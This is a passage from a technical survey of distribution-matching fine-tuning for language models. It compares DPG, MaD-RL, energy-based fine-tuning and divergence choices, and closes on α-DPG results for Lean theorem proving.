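| Hybrid: sports | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 31.9% |
| | Sports | 100% | 17.5% | 92.9% |
| Hybrid: art | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.6% |
| | Art | 100% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| Hybrid: business and politics | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 37.7% |
| | Business and politics | 100% | 10.1% | 82.4% |
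| Hybrid: science | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 28.8% |
| | Science | 100% | 1.2% | 74.7% |

Every share moved toward its target, and a single training run could raise some shares while lowering others. But the share of women never exceeded 38%, and science reached only half of its 40% target. In the hybrid runs, the rarer a profession was at the start, the further it ended from 100%. The science run also had the lowest share of women.

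Noise in the gradient explains little of the shortfall. Korbak and colleagues repeated the run for women. On a scale from 0 to 1, the base model scored 0.19, the model trained without the baseline 0.80, and the model trained with it 0.81. Besides the loose fit of the λ's, the measurement may account for part of the shortfall. Khalifa and colleagues measured the starting share of about 7% with nucleus sampling, which at each step keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. If they measured the final shares the same way, those shares describe this truncated distribution and not the policy itself.

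These results come from an older model with 117 million parameters, writing texts of about 40 tokens. They show that DPG can move a small model most of the way toward a population-level target, but they are weak evidence about current models. Kruszewski and colleagues have since applied the same family of algorithms to reasoning models, using the filtered target and a program that checks the answers.

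### Matching the shares of categories

*MaD-RL* also trains a model to produce a chosen mixture, but its target covers only categories of output, such as the language of an answer. For each prompt, the method samples a group of completions, sorts them into categories, and compares the observed shares with the desired ones. In the version that lowers the forward KL, the reward for a completion in category z is

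(desired share of z) / (observed share of z) − 1

This is DPG's pseudo-reward with the baseline, divided by Z and applied to categories instead of texts. Suppose a category's desired share is 20% and the group has 16 completions. Each completion in that category gets a reward of −0.6 if the category appears eight times, or 2.2 if it appears once. Counting the completions in each category replaces the importance weights, so there is no need to fit λ's or compute a(x).

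GDC's target keeps the base model's proportions within each group, while a category target fixes only each group's share. A policy that produced only two biographies with equal probability, one of a woman and one of a man, would therefore match a 50% category target exactly. MaD-RL relies on a KL penalty toward its starting model to preserve everything else. It also applies the mixture to each prompt separately, whereas the biography model had no prompts.

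The main experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters. It solved math problems in English, Chinese, Spanish, Hindi or French, and programming problems in Python, C++, Java, Go or JavaScript. The prompts did not name a language. One target distribution gave each of the five languages 20%. The other excluded two languages (English and Chinese, or Python and C++) and gave the remaining three a third each. Training combined the distributional reward with a reward for correct answers.

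On its own, the model wrote nearly all its math solutions in English and nearly all its programs in Python, so some categories would almost never have appeared in a group. The researchers therefore began with supervised training on correct solutions in all five languages. When reinforcement learning then rewarded only correctness, the model lost this mixture and drifted toward Chinese on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, toward Spanish on the harder MATH set, and back toward Python on programming.

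MaD-RL kept the mixture much closer to the target, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most log 2 ≈ 0.69. For the uniform target, the median divergence was below 0.005 on GSM8K and below 0.008 on MATH. However, supervised training had already made the mixture close to uniform, so MaD-RL mostly had to preserve it. The target with two excluded categories is a better test of steering, and its medians ranged from about 0.006 to 0.095, depending on the dataset and on which divergence supplied the reward.

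Accuracy was lower than with correctness-only training, at 80–84% instead of 87% on GSM8K, 38–45% instead of 47% on MATH, and 32–35% instead of 38% on programming. Some loss is unavoidable when the target moves answers out of the model's strongest languages. It is unclear from these results how much of the loss comes from this shift, because each policy also determined which problems it answered in which language.

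Rare categories caused the same problem that rare words cause in DPG. In some runs, a category in the target fell below 2% of completions. If all completions in a group belong to one category, they all get the same distributional reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so this reward becomes zero for every completion and can't bring the missing category back.

A separate synthetic test asked for one of five valid answers, such as the name of an ocean, and rewarded either an even spread or a spread over three of the five. On new topics, the divergence was between 0.05 and 0.20 when the prompt listed the options and between 0.14 and 0.43 when it did not. Without the list, invalid answers rose from at most 4% to at least 10%. The model had learned to spread its choices over a given list much better than it had learned to identify the valid answers itself.

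### Matching features of reference texts

Both GDC and MaD-RL require the user to name the features and the desired numbers. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, took both from existing material. Their method, energy-based fine-tuning, makes the average features of a model's completions match those of reference completions for the same prompt. The features φ are thousands of internal activations, which a frozen copy of the model produces when it reads a prompt and a completion. The reward for a sampled completion y is

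2 φ(y) · φ(reference) − 2 φ(y) · (average φ of the model's other completions)

The first term favors completions that resemble the reference. The second penalizes those that resemble the model's other samples, which discourages the model from repeating itself. One reference per prompt is enough for an unbiased gradient, because variation among references only adds a constant to the loss. If φ encoded only a completion's category, the expected reward would be twice the difference between that category's desired and actual shares, which matches MaD-RL's squared-error reward up to a factor of two.

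In the main coding experiment, Jelassi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100,000 programming prompts with reference solutions. They compared the method with supervised fine-tuning on the same data and with reinforcement learning that rewarded programs for passing unit tests. The table shows the best result for each method across the settings they tried.

| Training | Accuracy, most likely tokens | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Cross-entropy on held-out solutions |
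|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 48.4% | 42.4% | 71.5% | 0.338 |
| Supervised | 48.3% | 45.5% | 72.8% | 0.289 |
| Unit-test reward | 53.5% | 51.0% | 75.2% | 0.774 |
| Energy-based | 54.8% | 51.0% | 77.1% | 0.207 |

Energy-based fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning with a unit-test reward on pass@1 without running any tests. Reinforcement learning scored higher, at 52.9%, when it started from a model that had already had supervised training. The methods differed more in cross-entropy, which is lower when the model gives the reference solutions more probability. Reinforcement learning on unit tests more than doubled it. Energy-based fine-tuning brought it below the supervised result, even though supervised training minimizes cross-entropy directly. Energy-based fine-tuning usually includes a small cross-entropy term, but cross-entropy was still about 0.25 without it.

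The method also works where no test exists. It reached a pass@1 of 52.4% after training on raw Python files, compared with 46.7% for supervised training. The gains held for models of up to 7 billion parameters, the largest that Jelassi and colleagues tried. Training used completions of only 8 tokens, and each update is slower than a supervised one because the model must generate text.

The target here is the distribution behind the reference texts, as far as the features capture it, rather than an adjusted version of the base model. If the features are rich enough, only that distribution matches the reference texts' feature averages. Otherwise many distributions match them, and the feature-matching loss does not select the one closest to the base model. With an added KL penalty toward the base model, the optimum would have the same exponential form as in GDC, but with a separate set of λ's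 for each prompt. The experiments omit this penalty, so the base model serves only as the starting point and the source of the features.

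## Choosing the divergence

DPG minimizes the forward KL, but other divergences would also work. They all have the same ideal solution, but in practice policies only approximate the target, and the approximation they reach depends on the divergence. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, a standard way to fine-tune a language model on a reward, already uses a particular divergence, although it is usually described without reference to a target.

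### The divergence behind a KL penalty

KL-penalized reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model:

J(π) = E[r(x) − β · log(π(x)/a(x))], with x sampled from π

Korbak and colleagues proved that the policy with the highest J is the one with the lowest reverse KL to the tilted target, p(x) = a(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z. The proof writes out the reverse KL and inserts the formula for p:

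KL(π||p) = E[log π(x) − log a(x) − r(x)/β + log Z] = log Z − J(π)/β

Z and β do not depend on the policy, so J goes up exactly when the reverse KL goes down. The highest possible J is β · log Z, and only the tilted target reaches it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) explains that the equivalence also holds within any restricted family of policies. If a network cannot represent the tilted target, J is highest for the policy with the lowest reverse KL to the target among those the network can represent.

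In the four-answer example with β = 0.5, J is 0.72 for the tilted target, 0.65 for the filtered target, 0.50 for the base model and 0.40 for the always-B policy. The always-B policy earns the full reward, but the penalty puts it below the base model. A smaller β gives less protection against this policy. The filtered target beats it by 0.51β, which is 0.26 at β = 0.5 but only 0.005 at β = 0.01.

The penalized reward r(x) − β · log(π(x)/a(x)) changes with the policy, and so does DPG's pseudo-reward P(x)/π(x). For any reward R that depends on the policy, the gradient of its average has two terms:

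∇ E[R(x)] = E[R(x) ∇ log π(x)] + E[∇R(x)]

The term with ∇ log π(x) is the usual policy-gradient update, and the extra term accounts for the change in the reward. For the penalized reward, ∇R(x) is −β ∇ log π(x), which averages to zero, so the policy-gradient update alone maximizes J. For DPG, ∇R(x) is −(P(x)/π(x)) ∇ log π(x), so the extra term cancels the policy-gradient term. This is because the average pseudo-reward is Z for every policy, which makes its gradient zero. DPG keeps only the policy-gradient term, which is the gradient of −Z · KL(p||π) and not of any average reward.

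Common software does not optimize J exactly. Implementations of GRPO estimate the penalty with the K3 estimator, a/π − 1 + log(π/a). Its average is KL(π||a), the intended penalty. But training differentiates the formula while holding the samples fixed, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) points out that this gives a biased gradient. The log term contributes zero on average, which leaves −E[(a/π) ∇ log π]. This is the gradient of KL(a||π), which has the arguments swapped. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) credits this result to Tang and Munos.

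Reversing the direction of the KL penalty changes the optimal policy. With each of the four answers treated as a single token and β still at 0.5, the optimal policy is right 81% of the time instead of 88%, although B, C and D keep their relative proportions. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen et al., 2026) makes the general point that the penalty determines both the target and the divergence. Published results differ on which direction works better as a penalty. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports gains from KL(a||π), while *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports better results on math with KL(π||a).

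### One update rule for every f-divergence

If we write the target down explicitly, we can choose the divergence separately. An f-divergence compares two distributions through the ratio of their probabilities:

D(π||p) = Σ p(x) · f(π(x)/p(x))

Here f is any convex function with f(1) = 0. Taking f(t) = −log t gives the forward KL, and f(t) = t log t gives the reverse KL. Go and colleagues proved that one formula gives the gradient for the whole family, and they call the resulting algorithm f-DPG:

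∇ D(π||p) = E[f′(π(x)/p(x)) ∇ log π(x)], with x sampled from π

This follows from differentiating one term of the sum, which gives p · f′(π/p) · ∇π/p, where p cancels and ∇π equals π ∇ log π. For a text that the target excludes, p is zero and the ratio π/p is infinite, so f′ takes its limiting value. The theorem also requires the set of texts the policy can produce to stay the same during training, or to always include every text the target allows. Ordinary language models satisfy this because they give every text nonzero probability.

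Training should reduce the divergence, so the pseudo-reward is −f′(π/p). The pseudocode in Go and colleagues' paper has the opposite sign, which would increase the divergence. The pseudo-reward depends only on w = p(x)/π(x), which is above 1 for texts the policy produces too rarely and below 1 for texts it produces too often.

| Divergence | Pseudo-reward | Value when the target excludes the text |
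|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | w | 0 |
| Reverse KL | log w | −∞ |
| Total variation | ½ if w > 1, −½ if w < 1 | −½ |
| Jensen–Shannon | log((1 + w)/2) | −log 2 ≈ −0.69 |

The table leaves out an added constant for the reverse KL because, like a baseline, it doesn't change the expected update. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) lists half the table's value for Jensen–Shannon, because the usual definition of that divergence is half the one Go and colleagues use.

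For the forward KL, Z only rescales the pseudo-reward, and for the reverse KL, log Z only adds a constant to it. Total variation and Jensen–Shannon require an estimate of Z because they depend on whether w is above or below 1. f-DPG estimates Z during training, as DPG does. In a task where Go and colleagues could calculate Z, the estimate converged to the true value, and training with the true value gave about the same results as training with the estimate.

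### How strongly each divergence corrects a collapse

Suppose that during training, the policy in the four-answer example has nearly collapsed onto B, with probabilities of 0.02 for A, 0.90 for B, 0.07 for C and 0.01 for D. The tilted target with β = 0.25 suits the comparison because it gives A almost the same probability. The last four columns show the pseudo-rewards minus their average under the policy.

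| Answer | Policy | Target | w | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.02 | 0.018 | 0.90 | −0.10 | +0.15 | −0.08 | +0.04 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.589 | 0.65 | −0.35 | −0.16 | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| C | 0.07 | 0.295 | 4.21 | +3.21 | +1.70 | +0.92 | +1.04 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.098 | 9.82 | +8.82 | +2.54 | +0.92 | +1.78 |

All four divergences lower B and raise C and D. Plain reward maximization would still raise B's score the most.

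Multiplying these numbers by the policy's probabilities gives the expected change in each answer's score. For C, the change is 0.22 with the forward KL, 0.12 with the reverse KL, 0.06 with total variation and 0.07 with Jensen–Shannon. For D, it is 0.088 with the forward KL, 0.025 with the reverse KL, 0.009 with total variation and 0.018 with Jensen–Shannon. The overall scale of each divergence is arbitrary because the step size can compensate for it, so the ratio of D's change to C's is more informative. This ratio is 39% for the forward KL, 24% for Jensen–Shannon, 21% for the reverse KL and 14% for total variation. Total variation gives C and D the same pseudo-reward even though D is much further below its target.

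The contrast is greater for an answer that has almost disappeared. If D's probability under the policy falls to one in a million, its w is about 98,000. The forward KL still pushes D up by about 0.098 in expectation, the full difference between target and policy. The expected push is about 0.00001 for the reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon, and about 0.000001 for total variation. In principle, only the forward KL reliably brings back a lost answer, but D appears in only about one of every 3,900 batches of 256 samples. Training with the forward KL does nothing for D in the other batches, and when D does appear, the sample has a pseudo-reward of 98,000. That pseudo-reward would be about 11 with the reverse KL or Jensen–Shannon, and ½ with total variation.

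### Filtered targets rule out the reverse KL

The reverse KL is infinite for any policy that can produce an output the target excludes, as it was for the base model in the four-answer example. With a filtered target, this applies to every ordinary language model. The reverse KL is then infinite whether a policy gives an excluded answer once in a million times or 99% of the time, so it cannot guide training.

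The other three divergences remain finite. With the forward KL, A contributes nothing, because the target gives it zero probability. Training still discourages A, because any probability the policy gives to A is taken away from the answers in the target. Subtracting the average gives A a pseudo-reward of −1. Before this subtraction, the pseudo-reward for A is −½ with total variation and −0.69 with Jensen–Shannon.

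KL-penalized training can approach a filtered target only indirectly, by lowering β. Dymetman proved that the forward KL from the filtered target to the tilted one then goes to zero. In the four-answer example it is 0.127 at β = 0.5 and 0.018 at β = 0.25. The reverse KL between the same two distributions is infinite at every β, since the tilted target always includes some wrong answers. Lowering β also changes which imperfect policies the reverse KL favors. If μ is the share of correct answers, the identity for J becomes

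KL(π||p) = KL(π||a) − μ/β + log Z

As β shrinks, the μ/β term dominates the reverse KL to the tilted target. The nearly collapsed policy is right 98% of the time. Suppose another policy is right 94% of the time but has B, C and D in exactly the right proportions. The total variation distance to the filtered target is 0.32 for the collapsed policy and 0.06 for the other. But once β is below about 0.10, the collapsed policy has the lower reverse KL to the tilted target, because its advantage of four percentage points in accuracy outweighs its distorted proportions among the correct answers.

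### What happened when GPT-2 was trained with each

Go and colleagues compared the four divergences on 13 tasks, mostly using the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 to generate 40-token texts. One task asked for positive sentiment. Eight required a particular word, with a filtered and a tilted target for each of four words. Two set distributional constraints, and two had prompts: summarizing news articles and completing Python functions. The researchers tuned the training settings only for the forward KL and used them for all four divergences, which should have favored the forward KL. They measured each trained model's distance from the target with several divergences, including those it was not trained on.

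In the sentiment task, the reward was the logarithm of φ, a classifier's probability that the text was positive. With β = 0.1, the target multiplies each text's probability by φ¹⁰, so the factor for a text with φ = 0.99 is more than 900 times the factor for one with φ = 0.5. This was the only task where training on one divergence was clearly best at reducing that divergence but worse than the alternatives at reducing the rest. Training on the reverse KL, which here is ordinary KL-penalized reinforcement learning, gave by far the lowest reverse KL and the highest sentiment scores, but it failed to reduce the other three divergences. Training on the other divergences reduced all four, and Jensen–Shannon did best overall.

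The samples suggest that the reverse-KL model covered only part of the target distribution. They overlapped more with one another, with a self-BLEU of 0.70 compared with 0.62 to 0.65 for the other models. They were also more predictable to a separate language model, with a perplexity of 53 compared with about 59. Lower perplexity usually indicates more fluent text, so someone reading the samples one at a time might well prefer this model and not notice the loss of variety.

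The required words were "amazing", "restaurant", "amusing" and "Wikileaks", which appear in GPT-2's texts at rates between one in 1,000 and eight in a million. Here training with the forward KL did worst, even when Go and colleagues measured the result by the forward KL.

| Training divergence | Share of texts with the word | Self-BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 45% | 0.66 | 91 |
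| Total variation | 60% | 0.67 | 81 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66% | 0.67 | 80 |
| Reverse KL | 60% | 0.66 | 79 |

The reverse-KL row is not strictly comparable, because that version could train only on the tilted targets, and estimates of the forward KL are unreliable for rare words. But the forward-KL model also wrote the required word least often, so its poor result is unlikely to come from the estimates alone.

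Go and colleagues attribute the result to noise, and the pseudo-rewards make this plausible. When GPT-2 first writes "Wikileaks" before fine-tuning, w for the filtered target is 1 divided by the word's frequency, or 125,000. The pseudo-reward is also 125,000 with the forward KL, but 11 with Jensen–Shannon and ½ with total variation. With the forward KL, one lucky sample can therefore produce a very large update toward that text. The researchers also found that pseudo-rewards varied much more with the forward KL throughout training.

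Total variation had a different weakness on the distributional tasks. One task used regard, a classifier's score for how respectfully a text describes a group of people. GPT-2's average regard was 0.385 for texts about Muslims and 0.568 for texts about Christians, and the constraint was to raise the lower average to the higher one. On average, training raised the ratio between the two from 0.68 to 0.80, closing a little over a third of the gap. The base model was already close to the target, so w was near 1 for most texts. The pseudo-reward for total variation is −½ on one side of w = 1 and ½ on the other, however close w is to 1, which made its updates noisy.

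In the other distributional task, half of the biographies had to be about women and all had to be about scientists. Every other version did better than the forward KL. The reverse KL came closest to the requirements, apparently with some loss of diversity.

The summaries had to mention at least four named people, places or organizations, all of which had to appear in the article, and the Python functions had to compile. Jensen–Shannon came closer to the target than the forward KL in both tasks. The summaries also became more similar to human-written ones, although training used no human-written summaries.

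Across all tasks, the reverse KL tended to satisfy the requirements best but with the least diversity, while the forward KL tended to give the most diversity but satisfy them least. Jensen–Shannon was always on the Pareto frontier, so no other divergence gave both better alignment and more diversity. Its pseudo-reward grows slowly for texts that are too rare and never falls below −0.69 for texts that are too common, so neither kind of error can dominate training. Jensen–Shannon is therefore a sensible default, although it was not the best choice in every case.

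To test the effect of size, Go and colleagues repeated the sentiment task with GPT-2 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Larger models scored higher on sentiment, but the order of the four divergences stayed roughly the same. Go and colleagues expect this pattern to continue in larger models, though their evidence on size is limited to one task with short texts and one family of small models. Researchers have since used f-divergences to train models to reason. Kruszewski and colleagues used α-divergences, a family that runs from one KL divergence to the other, and *LAD* (2026) matches a target built from advantages, which measure how much better an answer is than average.

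### A model that cannot contain the target

Every divergence is zero at the target, but training with different divergences can still give different results. One possible reason is that the network cannot represent the target. The best policy it can represent then depends on the divergence, even with unlimited training and no noise. Dymetman calls this the misspecification gap and illustrates it with an example small enough to calculate exactly.

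The texts are sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens are the same. This makes 9 of the 27 sequences valid, and the base model produces a valid one about 35% of the time. The policy is a bigram model, which samples each token based only on the one before it. It cannot use the first token when sampling the last, so it cannot reproduce the filtered target.

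For a bigram policy to produce only valid sequences, each middle token must follow only one possible first token, which limits the policy to at most three different sequences. Neither KL-penalized training nor minimizing the forward KL gave a policy close to the filtered target. KL-penalized training at β = 0.2 put 97% of the policy's probability on 000, 111 and 222, which are three of the nine valid sequences. The bigram policy with the lowest forward KL gave reasonable probability to all nine, but it produced a valid sequence only 39% of the time.

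At β = 0.1 and below, at least 97% of the probability was on 000 alone. Dymetman presents this as a further effect of misspecification, but the restriction to bigram models cannot explain it. A bigram model can write 000, 111 and 222 in the base model's proportions as accurately as we like. That policy is just as valid as one that only writes 000 and is closer to the base model, so it has a higher J, and gradient ascent must have failed to find it.

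### The path and the noise of training

Dymetman confirmed that training can fail in this way without misspecification. A policy that conditions the last token on both earlier ones can represent the filtered target, but it still collapsed when β was small. Early in training, the steepest way to raise J is to make outputs valid quickly, which led the policy toward a single sequence before it could approach the target. Starting from a policy trained with a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse.

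*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result of this kind. The policy has a separate adjustable score for each answer, so it can represent any target with full support. The gradients are exact, so there is no noise, and the base model gives the best answer a probability of at least 1/6. Even so, for a reward constructed in the paper, REINFORCE makes the best answer extremely rare while the average reward keeps rising. Before the policy can stay within ε of the highest average reward, the probability of the best answer falls to roughly exp(−c/√ε), for some constant c. Recovery then takes a number of steps at least proportional to the inverse of that probability.

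The gradient favors answers that are already common, so the probability of a common answer with a slightly lower reward can grow much faster than that of a rarer answer with the highest reward. A KL penalty toward the base model does not prevent this. If the penalty is weak enough to let the policy get within ε of the best reward, it opposes this shift strongly only after the best answer's probability has fallen almost to zero. The example needs more than two reward levels because, with a yes/no reward, the average reward is the probability of a best answer, so one cannot rise while the other falls.

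Huang and colleagues propose penalizing the distance from a recent policy instead of the base model, and repeatedly replacing that reference with the latest policy. A strong penalty then makes each stage easy to solve without keeping the policy near its starting point. If each stage reached its tilted target exactly, k stages would end at a(x) · exp(k · r(x)/β) / Z, which is the tilted target for β/k. For example, two stages at β = 0.5 would lead to the same target as one stage at β = 0.25. Like Dymetman's warm start, this method reaches a sharp target through a series of milder ones.

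Go and colleagues also ran a test without misspecification on a real language model. They took a copy of GPT-2 that had been fine-tuned on film reviews and used f-DPG to train it back toward the original GPT-2. The policy could match the target exactly because both had the same architecture. With the reverse KL, the policy's entropy dropped sharply early in training, then recovered as the policy converged to the target. With total variation or Jensen–Shannon, the policy approached the target quickly and steadily. With the forward KL, it lagged far behind on every measure, and its total variation distance from the target even increased.

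With the reverse KL, entropy falls early even when the network can represent the target, so this early loss comes from the path training takes. The loss persists in the sentiment task, perhaps because the network could not match that target, although a harder optimization problem could have the same effect. Misspecification cannot explain the forward KL's slow progress, so noise is the likely cause.

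Larger batches made training with the forward KL less noisy, but even at a batch size of 2,048, the forward KL did worse than the other divergences in the "amazing" task. The problem comes from the importance weights rather than the forward KL. In the film-review test, training directly on texts sampled from the original GPT-2 would have lowered the forward KL without any weights. f-DPG draws all its samples from the current policy, so these experiments also don't measure how much a better proposal distribution would help.

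## Keeping every correct answer: precision, coverage and the dispute over reverse KL

When a program can check answers, the filtered target is a natural choice because it excludes every wrong answer and keeps every correct one. In 2025, Kruszewski and colleagues proposed training reasoning models toward this target. Ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable problems often makes a model more accurate on its first try but less likely to find a solution in hundreds of tries. Kruszewski and colleagues attribute this decline to the reverse KL, while other researchers attribute it to the target or to reward maximization itself.

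### Precision and coverage

Pass@1, the success rate on a single try, measures precision, and pass@k at a large k measures coverage. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 1% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 25.5% and its average pass@256 is 96%. If training raises the success rate on the first problem to 100% and lowers it on the second to zero, average pass@1 rises to 50% and average pass@256 falls to 50%.

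A policy that matched the filtered target exactly would solve on the first try every problem the base model has any chance of solving. The trade-off between precision and coverage arises only because the trained policy falls short of that target.

Coverage is also a weaker requirement than diversity. The always-B policy from the four-answer example has a perfect pass@256, even though it never produces two of the three correct answers.

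### The limit of a weak penalty

KL-penalized reinforcement learning aims at the tilted target, and a short calculation gives the distance from there to the filtered one. With a reward of 1 or 0, a correct answer has weight a(x) · exp(1/β) and a wrong answer has weight a(x). Dividing all the weights by exp(1/β) does not change the distribution. The correct answers then have a total weight of Z, the base model's pass rate, and the wrong answers have a total weight of

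ε = (1 − Z) · exp(−1/β)

The probability of a wrong answer is ε/(Z + ε), which is also the total variation distance to the filtered target. It goes to zero as β does.

Harder problems need a smaller β. At β = 0.25, the distance is 0.02 in the four-answer example but 0.64 for a problem that the base model solves 1% of the time. For that problem, β must drop to 0.1 before the distance falls below 0.005.

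### From the forward KL to a yes/no reward

Kruszewski and colleagues call their method α-DPG. It is f-DPG with the α-divergences, which run from the forward KL at α = 0 to the reverse KL at α = 1. The pseudo-reward is

min((p(x)/π(x))^(1 − α) − 1, M)

The cap M, set to 10 in the experiments, stops a single rare answer from dominating an update. The algorithm subtracts from each pseudo-reward the average pseudo-reward of the other sampled answers to the same prompt. It estimates Z for each prompt from four samples, and an estimate from 128 base-model samples gave no clear advantage.

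The table applies this formula to the collapsed policy from the previous section, with the filtered target. The last four columns show values minus their average under the policy. The final column uses the plain yes/no reward.

| Answer | Policy | Target | p/π | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.999 | Yes/no reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.91 | −0.980 | −0.98 |
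| B | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.33 | −0.09 | +0.020 | +0.02 |
| C | 0.07 | 0.30 | 4.29 | +3.29 | +1.16 | +0.022 | +0.02 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10.00 | +9.00 | +2.25 | +0.023 | +0.02 |

At α = 0.999, the exponent is 0.001, which turns every positive ratio into a number very close to 1 and leaves zero at zero, so the result depends almost entirely on whether the answer is correct. Training then raises B's score nearly 12 times as fast as C's, because the policy produces B much more often. For this policy, B loses probability only if α is below about 0.89.

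The cap weakens the forward KL's main advantage, its strong push on answers that have almost disappeared. If D's probability fell to one in a million, the cap would cut its pseudo-reward from about 100,000 to 10, and the expected push would be no stronger than with the reverse KL. Capped α-DPG can still keep answers from disappearing, but it is much less able to restore those that nearly have.

Kruszewski and colleagues also proved a formula that separates two kinds of error. If μ is the policy's share of correct answers, its α-divergence from the filtered target is

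(1 − μ^α) / (α(1 − α)) + μ^α · D

Here D is the α-divergence between the target and the policy's distribution over correct answers alone. The first term penalizes wrong answers, and the second penalizes wrong proportions among the correct ones. As α approaches 1, the first term grows without limit while the second stays finite. The previous section compared the collapsed policy, which is right 98% of the time, with one that is right 94% of the time and has perfect proportions. The collapsed policy has the lower divergence when α is above about 0.85.

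The first term also affects how training weighs gains on one problem against losses on another. It equals −log μ at α = 0 and is nearly proportional to 1 − μ when α is close to 1. Suppose a change to the network's shared parameters raises success on one problem from 50% to 100% but lowers it on a harder problem from 1% to 0.01%. The average reward nearly doubles, so training with α near 1 favors the change. The forward KL falls by 0.69 on the first problem but rises by 4.6 on the second, so training with α = 0 opposes the change. This is a reason to expect better coverage at low α, provided that training samples enough correct answers to hard problems. With four samples, a problem with a 1% success rate yields no correct answer 96% of the time.

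### The Lean experiment

Kruszewski and colleagues tested α-DPG on theorem proving in Lean, a proof assistant that checks formal proofs. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already had supervised training on Lean proofs. They used 10,000 solvable problems from the Lean Workbook dataset and held out 200 of them for testing. They trained the model with each method for 200 steps, sampling 512 proofs per step, and a proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it.

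The baselines included GRPO with and without a KL penalty, and three other policy-gradient methods without one: RLOO, GPG and ReMax. Two other baselines were designed to preserve diversity. One trains directly for pass@k, and the other gives a larger reward to correct proofs that have low probability under the policy.

The researchers sampled 256 proofs per test problem. The table's last column gives the entropy of the lemmas that the proofs cite, where higher values mean more variety.

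| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Lemma entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| GRPO | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| RLOO | 70.5% | 81.5% | 2.45 |
| GPG | 71.8% | 81.0% | 2.54 |
| ReMax | 69.6% | 84.5% | 2.92 |
| GRPO with KL penalty (β = 0.1) | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |
| Pass@k training | 55.9% | 87.5% | 4.27 |
| Reward for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% | 3.23 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% | 3.90 |
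| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.1% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.5 | 62.8% | 86.5% | 3.86 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.75 | 64.8% | 86.5% | 3.68 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.96 | 69.7% | 86.0% | 3.16 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.97 | 70.4% | 81.5% | 2.85 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |

Raising α increased precision and reduced both coverage and the variety of lemmas. At α = 0.999, the results were close to those of GRPO and GPG, as expected from the pseudo-rewards. At α = 0.25, the model had the best coverage of any method and a pass@1 almost seven points above the base model's. GRPO did much better than the base model on a single try, but by 16 tries the base model was doing better.

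Of the 200 test problems, the base model solved 173 at least once, GRPO solved 162, and α-DPG with α = 0.25 solved 177. α-DPG's lead of 15 problems over GRPO is substantial, but its lead of four over the base model is small. The neighboring settings α = 0.96 and α = 0.97 differ by nine problems, which gives an idea of how much chance can affect a single run.

After training at α = 0.25, the model failed all 256 tries on three problems that the base model had solved, so it must also have solved seven that the base model did not. GRPO and α = 0.999 made many more problems easy, which Kruszewski and colleagues define as a success rate of at least 80%, but they also lost more of the hard ones. Some of these changes are due to chance, because a model that solves a problem once in 256 tries on average will fail all 256 about 37% of the time.

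On the one problem the researchers checked, the solutions of all the trained models were also highly probable under the base model. The GRPO-trained model wrote the same proof 16 times on that problem.

Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that these results cover one base model and one kind of task. They also report that α-DPG is unstable without the cap when α is about 0.5 or lower.

### The argument against the reverse KL

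The argument of Kruszewski and colleagues has four premises:

1. Reinforcement learning with a checker and a KL penalty minimizes the reverse KL to the tilted target.
2. For small β, this target is close to the filtered one, which keeps every correct answer the base model can produce. The target therefore does not cause the loss of diversity.
3. The reverse KL heavily penalizes outputs that the target excludes, but it penalizes missing parts of the target only mildly.
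4. A real network cannot match the target exactly, so the divergence determines which parts it gives up.

They conclude that a different divergence would preserve more diversity.

Korbak and colleagues proved the first premise for any positive β, but GRPO, RLOO, GPG and ReMax all ran with β = 0 in the Lean experiment. Without a penalty there is no tilted target, and every policy that always answers correctly is optimal. These four methods solved between 4 and 11 fewer problems than the base model. GRPO with β = 0.1, the only baseline with a strong KL penalty, solved one more. The Lean results are therefore stronger evidence that removing the penalty is harmful than that using the reverse KL is harmful.

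The run with the penalty does not rule out the reverse KL as a cause of lost coverage either. At β = 0.1, the tilted target is right more than 99% of the time even on a problem that the base model solves once in 100 tries, but the trained model's pass@1 was only 60.7%, so it was still far from its target. It may have kept its coverage because it stayed close to the base model.

Kruszewski and colleagues treat β = 0 as the extreme case of the same problem, in which only REINFORCE remains. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from this case and attributes the pressure toward collapse to the expected-reward objective, which a KL penalty can counteract but not remove. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of that outcome. This is DPG's pseudo-reward with the reward alone as the target weight, so in the four-answer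 example it would give B, C and D a probability of one third each. A KL penalty can then keep the policy near the base model without also having to prevent collapse.

### Whether the target is already too narrow

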